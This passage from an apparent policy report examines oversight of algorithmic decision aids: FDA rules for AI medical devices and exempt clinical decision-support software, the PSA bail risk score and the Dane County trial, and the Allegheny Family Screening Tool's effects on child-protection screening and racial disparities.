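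Use of predetermined change control plans may also be rising. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a preprint with data to April 2026, found 34 radiology AI devices with plans, 22 of them cleared in 2025. For nine of the 34, FDA's database and the device's summary did not match, and the researchers had to resolve the discrepancy by hand. Users would probably also have trouble telling which devices have a plan.

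### Software that needs no approval

Change plans matter only for software that FDA regulates as a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some clinical decision-support software from that category. To be excluded, software must not analyse medical images or signals, so programs such as Transpara and Fibresolve do not qualify. It must work with medical information about a patient or about medicine generally, and it must support or advise a health professional. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), it must also let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software for a diagnosis or treatment decision.

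FDA had read these conditions narrowly since 2022. Software had to offer more than one recommendation to qualify. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, critics thought this forced developers to invent choices where clinical guidelines pointed to a single best treatment. FDA relaxed the rule in new guidance on 6 January 2026. It does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that offers only one recommendation if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency did not define "clinically appropriate" or change its interpretation of the statute. FDA still holds that such software may be a device, so it could later resume enforcement without a new law.

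*“Deregulation” on the Menu* (JD Supra) reports that FDA also removed the guidance's discussion of automation bias and time-critical decisions, both of which had counted against an exemption. *Stranger Things New FDA Updates Flip Expectations for the Med Tech Industry* (Health Law Advisor) notes that FDA had defended its stricter position only a year earlier, when it rejected a petition on the subject. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the agency issued the new guidance without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size.

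Lawyers disagree about how far the exemption now extends. Orrick's *FDA Eases Oversight for AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearables* (2026) describes FDA as keeping its oversight of software that influences time-critical care. This is hard to reconcile with the removal of that factor, unless such software fails to qualify for the exemption for another reason. A doctor with seconds to act has no time to review the software's reasoning, so the condition about independent review could still exclude it. AGG's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* supports this reading with an example in which software that estimates future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and laboratory results can be exempt, but software that predicts an imminent event is a regulated device.

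FDA checks neither the first version of exempt software nor any later one. The developer can replace the model at any time without a change plan and, unlike a company selling a device, has no duty to report adverse events. As of June 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no sign that FDA had authorised any device based on generative AI. Developers of language-model tools for doctors therefore have a strong incentive to design them to fit the exemption.

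### Whether a clinician's review can replace FDA's

The exemption is based on the assumption that a doctor who can check the software's reasoning will catch its errors. The legal test is whether the developer intends the software to let doctors review the basis for a recommendation, not whether doctors actually review it or notice when the recommendation is wrong.

Experiments give reasons to doubt both. Developers can show the basis for a recommendation by adding citations. In the study of 46 physicians described earlier, citations made doctors much less likely to resist wrong advice. A feature that helps software qualify for the exemption may therefore make the doctor's review less reliable.

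Even a careful doctor sees too few cases to notice a gradual decline in a tool's accuracy. If she uses the tool for 200 patients a year and an update raises its error rate from 5% to 7%, she would expect 14 errors instead of 10. That difference could easily be chance, and she would count only the errors she recognised. Someone who pooled the records of 100 such doctors would expect 1,400 errors instead of 1,000 and would almost certainly notice the change.

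A doctor can catch problems that FDA cannot, such as a recommendation that ignores a patient's other illness. FDA review is also often less demanding than people assume. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that 510(k) clearance does not require prospective testing on people. Exempting software from FDA review may lose little when the software is low-risk and repeats an established guideline. The case for exemption is much weaker when the software combines information in ways a doctor cannot retrace, or gives the doctor only one recommendation to accept or reject.

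A developer could directly test whether independent review works for a particular tool by giving doctors a set of cases in which some of the recommendations are wrong and counting how many of the errors they catch. The four conditions don't require this test, although it would cost far less than a clinical trial.

### Recalls

Recalls are the most visible sign of problems after authorisation. Lee and colleagues matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found that 60 of them (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 recalls. Of the 182 recalls, 79 came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Publicly traded companies accounted for 53% of the devices but 92% of the recalls.

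The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation as for devices with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in the raw numbers for 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled by August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one.

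The link became much weaker once Ren and colleagues accounted for other differences. For a typical device with no safety reports, they estimated a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and both figures were very uncertain. Hardware may be one reason, since manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment but only 2.1% of software-only devices. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this difference, so some recalls in their analysis may reflect faulty equipment more than untested algorithms.

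Problems with use, which include failures to use a device as the manufacturer expected, were reported for 12 of the 43 recalled devices, more than any other type of problem. Software faults were next, with 11. Devices with reported use problems had about three times the risk of recall, although the uncertainty range (0.97 to 10.71) just includes 1, which would mean no difference. This is a reason for caution about relying on users to catch errors, but the category is broad, and neither study tested whether doctors' review prevented harm.

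Recall counts are also a poor measure of safety. A large company with many customers and a good complaints system will hear about more faults than a small one, which may partly explain the figures for publicly traded companies. Lee and colleagues could not count faults that a manufacturer fixed through an ordinary software update without calling it a recall.

### Monitoring after approval

Manufacturers of regulated devices must report adverse events, but these reports can miss a gradual decline in a device's performance, as they can in Swedish breast screening. The FDA recognises this problem in its guidance on change plans, where it asks manufacturers how they will track misdiagnoses that do not count as adverse events, how they will detect declining performance for particular groups of patients, and whether they can return to an earlier version.

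Outsiders cannot see how manufacturers answer these questions. *Evaluating Transparency* found no public summary of a radiology change plan that described continuous monitoring or a threshold at which a drop in performance would trigger retraining. The full plans may contain both, but without a published threshold, a hospital that notices a fall in accuracy cannot tell whether the manufacturer promised to act on it.

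FDA has been considering stronger monitoring. *From Bench to Bedside* reports that the agency's 2025 draft guidance on AI devices discusses plans for detecting data drift, which occurs when the patients or images a model is used on come to differ from those it learned from. In September 2025 FDA asked the public how best to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Congress then told the agency to report whether it needs new legal powers to oversee devices after deployment. According to the Congressional Research Service, some people want new powers, while others think the existing ones are flexible enough.

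Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA could grant clearances that expire unless the manufacturer produces confirming data. A device with little clinical evidence can now stay on the market until somebody finds a fault, and the manufacturer, who is best placed to look for one, has little reason to do so. An expiry date would give the manufacturer a reason, though small companies would find the extra studies harder to afford than large ones.

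## Risk scores for bail judges in the United States

American courts use much simpler decision aids than hospitals do. Soon after an arrest, a judge holds a short hearing to decide whether the defendant may go home before trial, and on what conditions. The defendant has not been convicted, so there is broad agreement that judges should avoid jailing anyone who doesn't seem likely to miss court or commit a crime. In many places, the judge receives a score for each of those risks.

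One widely used tool is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the foundation Arnold Ventures developed with criminal justice researchers. It works by adding up points. A clerk could do the sums on paper, but the rules for using the PSA forbid this because people make arithmetic mistakes.

### From nine facts to a recommendation

The PSA uses nine facts about a defendant, according to *How the PSA Works* from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), which trains courts to use the tool. Three concern the arrest: the defendant's age at the time, whether the charge is violent, and whether another charge was already pending. The other six concern the defendant's record of convictions, missed hearings and incarceration. The tool does not use race or gender. It scores the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6, and adds a flag if the risk of a violent arrest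 is high.

Suppose police arrest a 22-year-old for shoplifting while he has another charge pending. He has one misdemeanour conviction and missed one hearing last year. NACDL's *PSA Scoring Grids*, published by the American association of criminal defence lawyers, would give him these points:

| Fact | Points for missing court | Points for a new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Under 23 | 0 | 2 |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 |
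| Misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 |
| One missed hearing in the past two years | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 7 |

Fixed tables convert the totals to the six-point scales. A local policy called a release conditions matrix then turns the two scores into a recommendation. Suppose the scores are 4 for missing court and 5 for a new arrest. Boone County Adult Court Services' *Boone County, Missouri Release Conditions Matrix (RCM)* assigns this pair to release at the strictest of three levels, with court-date reminders and a weekly check-in. The City of New Orleans has five levels and would put the same man on the fourth, or on the fifth if he had a violence flag.

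A county uses the matrix to set how much risk it will tolerate. The scores alone cannot determine that level, because most defendants comply even in the highest-risk groups. In Boone County, defendants with the worst score for missing court have a 60% chance of appearing, and those with the worst score for a new arrest have a 70% chance of avoiding one.

Judges may accept, change or ignore the recommendation. They also have information that the PSA leaves out. In Dane County, Wisconsin, they read a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and the defence lawyer may describe the defendant's job and family.

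### Outcomes that nobody sees

A judge who jails someone unnecessarily may never find out, because a person in jail cannot show that they would have come to court. In breast screening, by contrast, a tumour that radiologists miss is usually found later.

Judges and algorithms are hard to compare because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed court if released. Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 14 of those 70 miss court. An algorithm would also have released 70, but the judge jailed 15 of them. Nobody knows how many of those 15 would have missed court. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

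The 15 jailed defendants may be riskier than released defendants with the same scores, because the judge may have jailed them for reasons missing from the data, such as a remark about leaving the state. Assuming that the two groups would have behaved the same if released would then make the algorithm look better than it is. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) add that a judge's decision may involve more than prediction. At sentencing, for example, a judge may also want to punish a serious crime or deter others.

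### The Dane County experiment

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a randomised trial in Dane County that avoided the problem of missing outcomes. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit. The judge then chose between a signature bond, which is a promise to return, and cash bail, which the defendant must deposit to go free. The county's matrix recommended one or the other. APPR now advises courts never to include money bail or detention in a matrix.

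Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, which the journal PNAS published in 2025, analysed 1,891 cases from the trial's first year. Their counts give the following picture:

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| PSA recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
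| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Judges agreed with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) about 70% of the time without seeing it, which is as often as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe them as following it. Seeing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, or about one more case in 18, and barely changed how many defendants had to post bail.

Whether those changes made decisions more accurate depends partly on how many people paid or stayed in jail unnecessarily, which nobody can observe. Random assignment solves this. The two groups should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond, and each of those people gets either a correct release or unnecessary bail:

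correct releases + unnecessary bail = the same share in both groups.

If correct releases rise by one percentage point, unnecessary bail must have fallen by one point, even though its total remains unknown.

Counts that Imai and colleagues published from an earlier version of the data illustrate this. Without the PSA, 52.4% of defendants got a signature bond and committed no recorded new crime, and 22.4% got one and committed a recorded new crime. With the PSA, the figures were 53.1% and 21.3%. Unnecessary bail therefore fell by 0.7 points and mistaken releases by 1.1, so total errors fell by about 1.7 points. The same calculation for missed court dates shows that errors rose by 0.8 points.

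Both changes are well within the range of chance. A simple comparison of this size has a margin of error of about seven points either way, so it could miss a modest improvement. Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data and adjusted for defendants' characteristics. They found no significant change in accuracy for missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes.

### How the score would have done alone

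The PSA never decided a case alone in the trial, but the researchers knew its recommendation in every case. Whenever its recommendation matched the judge's decision, the errors were the same. When the PSA recommended cash bail and the judge released the defendant, the records show which was right. The outcome is unknown only when the judge required bail and the PSA recommended release, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated how the PSA would compare with the judge under the best and worst assumptions about those defendants.

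The counts for violent crime allow a rough comparison of the PSA's errors with the judge's. In the group whose judge had not seen the PSA, it recommended bail for 195 people whom the judge released. Only 36 of all the people released on a signature bond in that group went on to commit a recorded violent crime. Even if all 36 were among the 195, the PSA would have been wrong about 159 people and the judge about 36, a difference of 123 errors. The judge also required bail for 89 people against the PSA's recommendation. Even if the PSA had been right about all 89, it would still have made 34 more errors than the judge across the two sets of disagreements.

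This test is harsh because it counts bail as an error if the person was not violent, even though the PSA may have recommended bail for someone who was likely to miss court. For missed court dates and new crimes of all kinds, the PSA would clearly have led to more unnecessary bail than the judge did, but the evidence on total errors is less conclusive.

The comparison also depends on how bad each error is considered to be. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge alone was clearly better if unnecessary bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date, or at least 0.35 times as bad as a violent crime. Many people would consider a violent crime more than three times as bad as unnecessary bail, and at that weighting the data do not show clearly which is better. The PSA alone was not clearly better at any weighting the researchers tried.

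They also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and asked it to choose between bail and release. Llama 3 would also have required more unnecessary bail than the judge. It is far behind current models, so the result is mainly of historical interest. But a better model given the same inputs would still lack whatever the judge learned from the police statement and the lawyers.

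The findings come from about 40% of the trial's cases, all in one county. Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method. Their measure counts bail as correct whenever the person would have offended without it, even if bail did not prevent the offence.

### Why simulations promise more

According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues simulated bail decisions by a machine-learning model and found that crime could fall by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court. Kleinberg and colleagues could not observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. But because the court assigned cases at random to judges of differing leniency, they could use the more lenient judges' cases to estimate how some of the people jailed by stricter judges would have behaved.

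Judges in the study released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with 48%. They tended to be too lenient with high-risk defendants facing minor charges and too strict with low-risk defendants facing serious ones. A model trained to imitate the judges did better than they did, probably because it copied their general approach without their inconsistency.

Part of the contrast with Dane County comes from the choice of cut-off. Among defendants whose judge had not seen the PSA, the tool recommended bail for 36.5%, while the judge required it for 25.2%. A stricter cut-off produces more unnecessary bail even if the tool ranks defendants well. The county could have relaxed its matrix without changing any scores. Kleinberg's model also used far more complex calculations than the PSA, although studies disagree about how much such methods improve predictions from a short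 list of facts.

A simulation also assumes that people will follow the algorithm's decisions. Virginia introduced a risk assessment in 2003 to help judges keep low-risk offenders out of prison. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges often overrode the tool and that its influence declined over time. When judges departed from it, they tended to give more lenient sentences to people with jobs and longer ones to Black defendants. Stevenson and Doleac's simulation suggests that following every recommendation would have led to shorter sentences and less imprisonment, with slightly more reoffending. They call this tentative, because it assumes that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score.

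### The few judges whose overrides help

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied overrides judge by judge in a large mid-Atlantic city. Lenient judges will see more missed hearings and arrests than strict ones, regardless of skill, so they compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. To estimate the missing outcomes for detained defendants, they used differences between judges, who received cases more or less at random.

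On average, overrides raised misconduct, meaning missed hearings and new arrests, by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% could have done better by flipping a coin. The other 10%, about six of the 62 judges in the study, beat the algorithm.

The successful judges had similar politics and experience to their colleagues, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often, and for apparently similar defendants. The two groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the successful judges gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, while the less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address and became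 stricter with low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a violent crime while on release.

These findings count against letting all judges override the algorithm and against banning overrides altogether. A court could in theory let only its best judges depart from the algorithm, but it would need many decisions to identify them, and restricting the other judges would raise questions about their independence. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which extra facts are worth considering.

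### What modest effects mean

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges, and they see no evidence of over-reliance. The Dane County and Virginia results support the first conclusion, but other evidence is less consistent with it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review cites a 2019 analysis by Viljoen and colleagues of 22 studies, in which risk tools reduced the odds of incarceration by 37%. That would be a large change, cutting an incarceration rate of 40% to about 30%, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, also found that lenient recommendations to bail judges increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, so an explicit recommendation can matter more than a score.

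The conclusion about over-reliance is weaker, because a judge can override an algorithm often and still accept its worst advice. Researchers can detect automation bias only if they know when the advice was wrong, and in bail cases they often cannot know this. The tools that courts have tested are also fairly crude, so the finding may not apply to more accurate ones.

Judges may also follow a tool to protect themselves. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct barely changed.

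### Who retests the scores

APPR's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022) separates requirements for courts from recommendations. Courts must not change the nine factors or the points. They should validate the PSA by checking its predictions against local outcomes, either before using it or after one year, and then again "every few years". A team that includes community members should also review their pretrial practices at least every three to six months.

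Outside researchers often do the validation. Policy Research Associates' *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) tested accuracy overall, by race and by gender. The research institute RTI International did the validation in Kentucky, and DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues' *Public safety assessment* (2020) reports that the Arnold foundation, which created the tool, funded that work. Makers of medical devices also pay for studies of their own products, but the FDA then reviews the evidence. APPR's guidance does not provide for a similar review.

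APPR can revise the scoring rules. In March 2022 it replaced the April 2020 manual with the *PSA Scoring Manual 2022 Edition* (2022), which allows courts that had already validated the PSA to keep the old rules, so two courts can score the same record differently.

The guidance includes no minimum accuracy and no steps for a court to take after a poor result. A court cannot adjust the points to fit its own population. It can redraw its matrix, change its other pretrial practices or stop using the PSA, but it does not have to.

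A tool can also rank defendants well but give judges inaccurate percentages. Studies usually report the AUC. For missed court dates, this is the probability that a randomly chosen person who misses court has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who appears. Random scores would give 0.5. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools with AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. The AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people. In Boone County, defendants who score 4 for missing court have a 71% chance of appearing. If reminders halved missed hearings at every score, about 85% of that group would appear. The ranking could be as good as before, but the 71% on the judge's sheet would be much too low. Few validation studies check whether such percentages are correct.

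Validation also leaves out the people who stayed in jail, and small counties have little data on those who were released. If 50 released defendants have a certain score and 60% of them appear in court, the true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 74%. Splitting these defendants by race or gender makes the estimates even less certain.

Even an accurate score may not improve decisions. The best way for a court to find out is to withhold the score in a random selection of cases, as Dane County did. The county began introducing the PSA in December 2016 and received the trial's results in January 2024, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *Dane County CJC Learns Results of Multi-Year Justice Study* (2024). Reliably detecting a three-point drop in errors with a simple comparison would take more than 11,000 cases in each group, or about 12 years of cases at the rate of the trial's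 first year. Counties would have to pool their cases to get an answer sooner.

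## Child-protection calls in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes it as the first automated predictive model to help child-protection workers make decisions. When the tool predicts a high enough risk to a child, the county investigates the family unless a supervisor agrees not to, whereas bail judges can ignore a risk score without asking anyone.

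### From the call to the decision

Reports come from teachers, doctors, police, relatives and neighbours. State staff first sort them by type. Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every report of abuse, so the score plays no part in those cases. The county decides whether to investigate the remaining reports, which mostly concern neglect and make up about 85% of the total. It investigates a little under half of these.

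A screener takes down the allegation and looks up the family in a county database that links records from child protection, the courts, the jail and other services. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that screeners take 25 to 35 minutes on average from answering the call to finishing the report. Before 2016, screeners had the same records but little guidance on how to use them, and the county could not tell whether they had looked. Screeners also almost never learned what later happened to a family, so they had little chance to improve.

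The screener now runs the tool after reading the allegation and the records. For each child in the home, the tool estimates the probability that a court will order the child's removal within two years if the county investigates. It then converts the probability to a score from 1 to 20, with about 5% of the children in the developers' test data at each score. A score of 20 therefore means that a child ranks in the top 5%, but it is easy to mistake for a prediction that removal is likely. Fewer than half of the people with the highest score are removed, according to *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union.

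The screener never sees the separate scores. The highest one in the household, together with the children's ages, determines what appears on the screen:

| Household | What the screener sees | Default |
|---|---|---|
| A score of 18 or more, and a child under 16 | A high-risk label without a number | Investigate, unless a supervisor approves closing the report |
| No score above 12, and no child under 7 | A low-risk label without a number | Close the report, though the screener may choose to investigate without special approval |
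| Any other household | The highest score | None |

The stricter approval rule for high-risk households makes sense if failing to help a child in danger is worse than investigating a family unnecessarily. But investigations are intrusive and can last up to 60 days. An investigator visits the home, talks to people such as teachers and relatives, and may collect medical records. Investigators do not see the score, so the tool can affect removals only by changing which families they visit.

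A risk score that comes without a default decision may have little influence. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) examined verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention only to very high or very low scores. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the algorithm overemphasised the past and lacked context, and they seldom changed a decision to match it.

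### Effects on the racial gap

About 13.5% of the county's residents are Black, but about half of the reports involve a Black child. Rittenhouse and her co-authors asked whether the tool made this disparity better or worse at the next stage, when the county chooses whom to investigate. Two of the three, Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, have a stake in the answer. The county contracted them to build the tool, and they still work with the county on other projects. They also disclose interests in Social Data Analytics, a consulting company. Other researchers can apply to the county for the data and check the results.

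Their first design compares neglect reports from before and after the tool's introduction in August 2016, using 79,725 reports made between January 2010 and September 2019. Before the tool, the county was 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only White children. If investigation rates for the two groups would have moved in parallel without the tool, the change in this gap is the tool's effect.

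That assumption would fail if the county had adopted another policy against racial disparities at about the same time. For removals, Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore added a second design with abuse reports as a control group. The county investigates all of those whatever the score, so another policy should have changed the racial gap in removals for both types of report, while the tool should have changed it only for neglect. After adjustment for the allegations, the children's ages and similar facts, the calculation is

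effect of the tool = change in the gap for neglect − change in the gap for abuse = −1.8 − (−0.1) = −1.7 percentage points.

This control group cannot help with screening decisions, because the investigation rate for abuse reports is always 100%. The main results are:

| Outcome | Racial gap before | Change | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigations, all neglect reports | 10.9 points | −3.3 | 31% |
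| Investigations, similar reports with the same score | 6.4 points | −3.1 | 48% |
| Investigations, scores of 18 to 20 | 9.2 points | −6.0 | 65% |
| Removals within three months, before and after | 3.7 points | −1.9 | 51% |
| Removals within three months, with control group | 3.5 points | −1.7 | 48% |

The standard error of the 1.7-point estimate for removals implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 3.5 points to a rise of about 0.1, so the estimate just misses the usual standard for statistical significance. The gap in investigations narrowed sharply when the county introduced the tool but widened again in later years.

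The fall lasted among families with the highest scores, where the default usually applies. If the tool didn't cause this, some other change must have affected high-scoring families most, and differently by race. The opioid crisis, which mainly affected White communities, might have done so, although the researchers adjusted for reports that mentioned drugs or alcohol. The default is a more likely explanation. It also fits individual screeners' behaviour, since the few with very large racial gaps in their decisions moved closer to their colleagues after 2016.

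The gap between Black and White families' investigation rates seems to have shrunk partly because the county investigated White families whom screeners would once have passed over. The share of reports that the county closed but that still led to a removal within six months fell from 1.50% to 1.17% for White families and from 3.02% to 2.70% for Black families. Investigations that found nothing to substantiate the allegation also became rarer for both groups.

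Among high-scoring families, however, more investigations ended without a removal. Some of those families may have received useful help at home, while others may only have had a frightening few weeks. Rittenhouse and colleagues think this harm probably did not outweigh the benefits, but they did not measure how children fared outside the child-protection system.

### When the tool displayed wrong scores

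From the launch until February 2019, a technical fault gave the tool some wrong inputs. Some database queries returned zero for families who did have a record, so the displayed scores tended to be too low, though most were close to the correct ones. Screeners did not know about the fault, but they could see the correct records in the county's database.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones screeners saw up to December 2017. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners sent almost 60% to investigation when the correct score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. Later outcomes supported these decisions, as more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

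Screeners and supervisors often overrode the default, even though it was officially called "mandatory screen-in" at the time. The county investigated 66% of the reports that carried the label and 57% of those that carried it by mistake, so staff overrode wrong labels somewhat more often than correct ones. Some of the wrongly labelled families may have had a correct score of 17, just below the cut-off, so investigating them was not necessarily a mistake.

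This is one of the few cases in which researchers could observe how people handle wrong algorithmic advice in real decisions, and the results are more encouraging than most laboratory evidence. But the screeners may have done well without noticing that a score was wrong. They had heard the allegation and read the records before the score appeared, and may have trusted their own impression. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that these screeners had learned the job without a score, and wonder whether people hired later would do as well.

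Cheng and Chouldechova studied that question with data from December 2016 onwards. Screeners who started after the tool's launch followed the scores more closely than those who had worked without it. The veterans were more likely to investigate, even when the score was the same and the facts were similar. But Cheng and Chouldechova found no evidence that experience affected how well screeners compensated for the fault. The early signs of lost skill are therefore weak, though three years is a short time to look for them.

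Some screeners dealt sensibly with individual reports, but that did not fix the software, and the fault lasted two and a half years. Each screener saw one family at a time and had no correct score for comparison. The county could probably have found the problem much sooner by recalculating a sample of scores from the full records every week and checking them against the scores shown on screen.

### What the score would have done alone

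Another group of researchers compared the county's decisions with a hypothetical policy under which the score alone decides. They first published the comparison in 2022. The county then sent them corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, ran it again:

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
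|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

Part of the difference comes from the cut-off the researchers chose for the hypothetical policy, which would have investigated 58% of all children, many more than the workers did. If the county had investigated only the children with the "mandatory" label, it would have investigated 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of White children, a smaller gap of 11.7 points but still larger than the one the workers produced. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison is theoretical, because the county never meant the score to decide alone. The comparison is still a useful warning to any agency considering removing its screeners to save money.

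The first version of the comparison had also found the score 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the workers. With the corrected data it was 2 points less accurate, and the researchers withdrew any conclusion about which was better. Accuracy here means predicting the outcomes the tool was built to predict, but screeners also consider whether a child is in danger now.

One study found that workers using the tool produced smaller racial disparities than the score alone would have, and another found that they produced smaller disparities than workers did before 2016. These findings are compatible because they use different baselines. But the corrected data give reason to doubt the size of the tool's effect. In those data, the racial gap fell only 0.7 points, from 7.8 before the launch to 7.1 after it, compared with a fall of 3.3 points in the 2026 study. Stapleton and colleagues counted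 individual children from 2015 to mid-2018 and did not adjust for other changes, while Rittenhouse and colleagues counted reports over almost ten years. The evidence of a benefit for high-scoring families looks fairly strong, but the estimated benefit across all neglect reports depends a good deal on how researchers measure it.

### Predicting the agency's own behaviour

The ACLU objects to the tool predicting removals. The agency requests removals and a court orders them, so the model learns which families the authorities have separated in the past. If they removed some children mainly because the parents were poor, the model will treat signs of poverty as signs of danger. It will also miss severe maltreatment that never came to the agency's notice. Once the score affects who gets investigated, it also affects which children can be removed, and future versions may learn from those removals.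 This feedback had barely begun in the version the ACLU audited, because its training data covered reports from 2010 to 2014, before the tool existed.

The tool does not use race, but it uses records that differ greatly by race, and some of them are permanent. The audited version recorded whether anyone in the household had ever been in the county jail, on juvenile probation or eligible for certain public benefits. At least one of the jail records applied to 65% of households with a Black member and to 40% of others. For juvenile probation, the figures were 27% and 9%. A parent who spent a night in jail twenty years ago cannot lower that part of the score, even if no conviction followed.

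Records of mental-health or addiction treatment could raise a score by up to three points. The records come from public agencies, so a parent who pays for private therapy probably doesn't appear in them and can get a lower score than a poorer parent with the same illness.

The ACLU also criticises showing only the highest score in a household. It gives the example of a family with children aged 5, 10 and 15, whose scores are 5, 10 and 18. A report about the five-year-old puts the whole family under the high-risk default because of the teenager's score. Under this rule, 33% of households with a Black member would have received the high-risk label, compared with 20% of other households. In the county's defence, its staff must assess every child in the home, whichever one the caller mentions. But screeners could do that better if they saw every child's score.

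When the ACLU retrained the model without the permanent markers, its AUC, the measure of ranking used for bail scores, fell only from 0.739 to 0.737. The county could therefore have removed the markers with almost no loss of accuracy, but a racial gap would have remained. Among reports with five or more people, the gap in recommended investigations fell from 17.4 points to 15.6, presumably because the remaining records contain much of the same information.

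The county has answered only part of this criticism. The ACLU asked it for comment in January and February 2023 and had received none when the audit appeared. According to an Associated Press report in Youth Today, a county spokesman did not answer detailed questions about the criticism and cited a policy of not commenting on legal matters. The closest thing to a reply is *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, an undated summary from the county's Department of Human Services. In it, the department argues that the tool should be compared with the alternatives, which are often manual and inconsistent, and that the county had no structured risk assessment before the tool. The department also credits the tool with cutting the racial gap in investigations of the highest-risk reports by 83%, well above the 65% in the published study.

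That is a reasonable answer to the charge that the tool worsens racial disparities. It does not address the complaint about disability, or justify a permanent mark against a family when the mark adds so little accuracy. It also cannot settle whether removals are a good measure of danger, because the studies behind it use removals too.

Injuries would be a more independent measure. *Better Together?* (2025), a randomised trial by Grimon and Mills at another agency, gave workers a risk score for some reports but not others. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, access to the score reduced the number of children who went to hospital with injuries. It also reduced racial disparities, mainly among low-risk children. The agency had no default, and only 4% of the children it dealt with were Black, so the result may not carry over to Allegheny County. But the trial shows that an agency can test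 such a tool without using its own decisions to measure success.

### A county that regulates its own tool

The Department of Human Services runs the hotline, owns the tool and decides when to change it. Its main revisions up to 2019 were these:

- In December 2016 it fixed a problem that had left the tool unable to score children with no earlier records.
- In November 2018 it replaced the original model and added the low-risk label, at first only for households with low scores and no child under 12.
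- In January 2019 it updated the new model because the available data had changed.
- In October 2019 it extended the low-risk label to more families, including those with children as young as seven.

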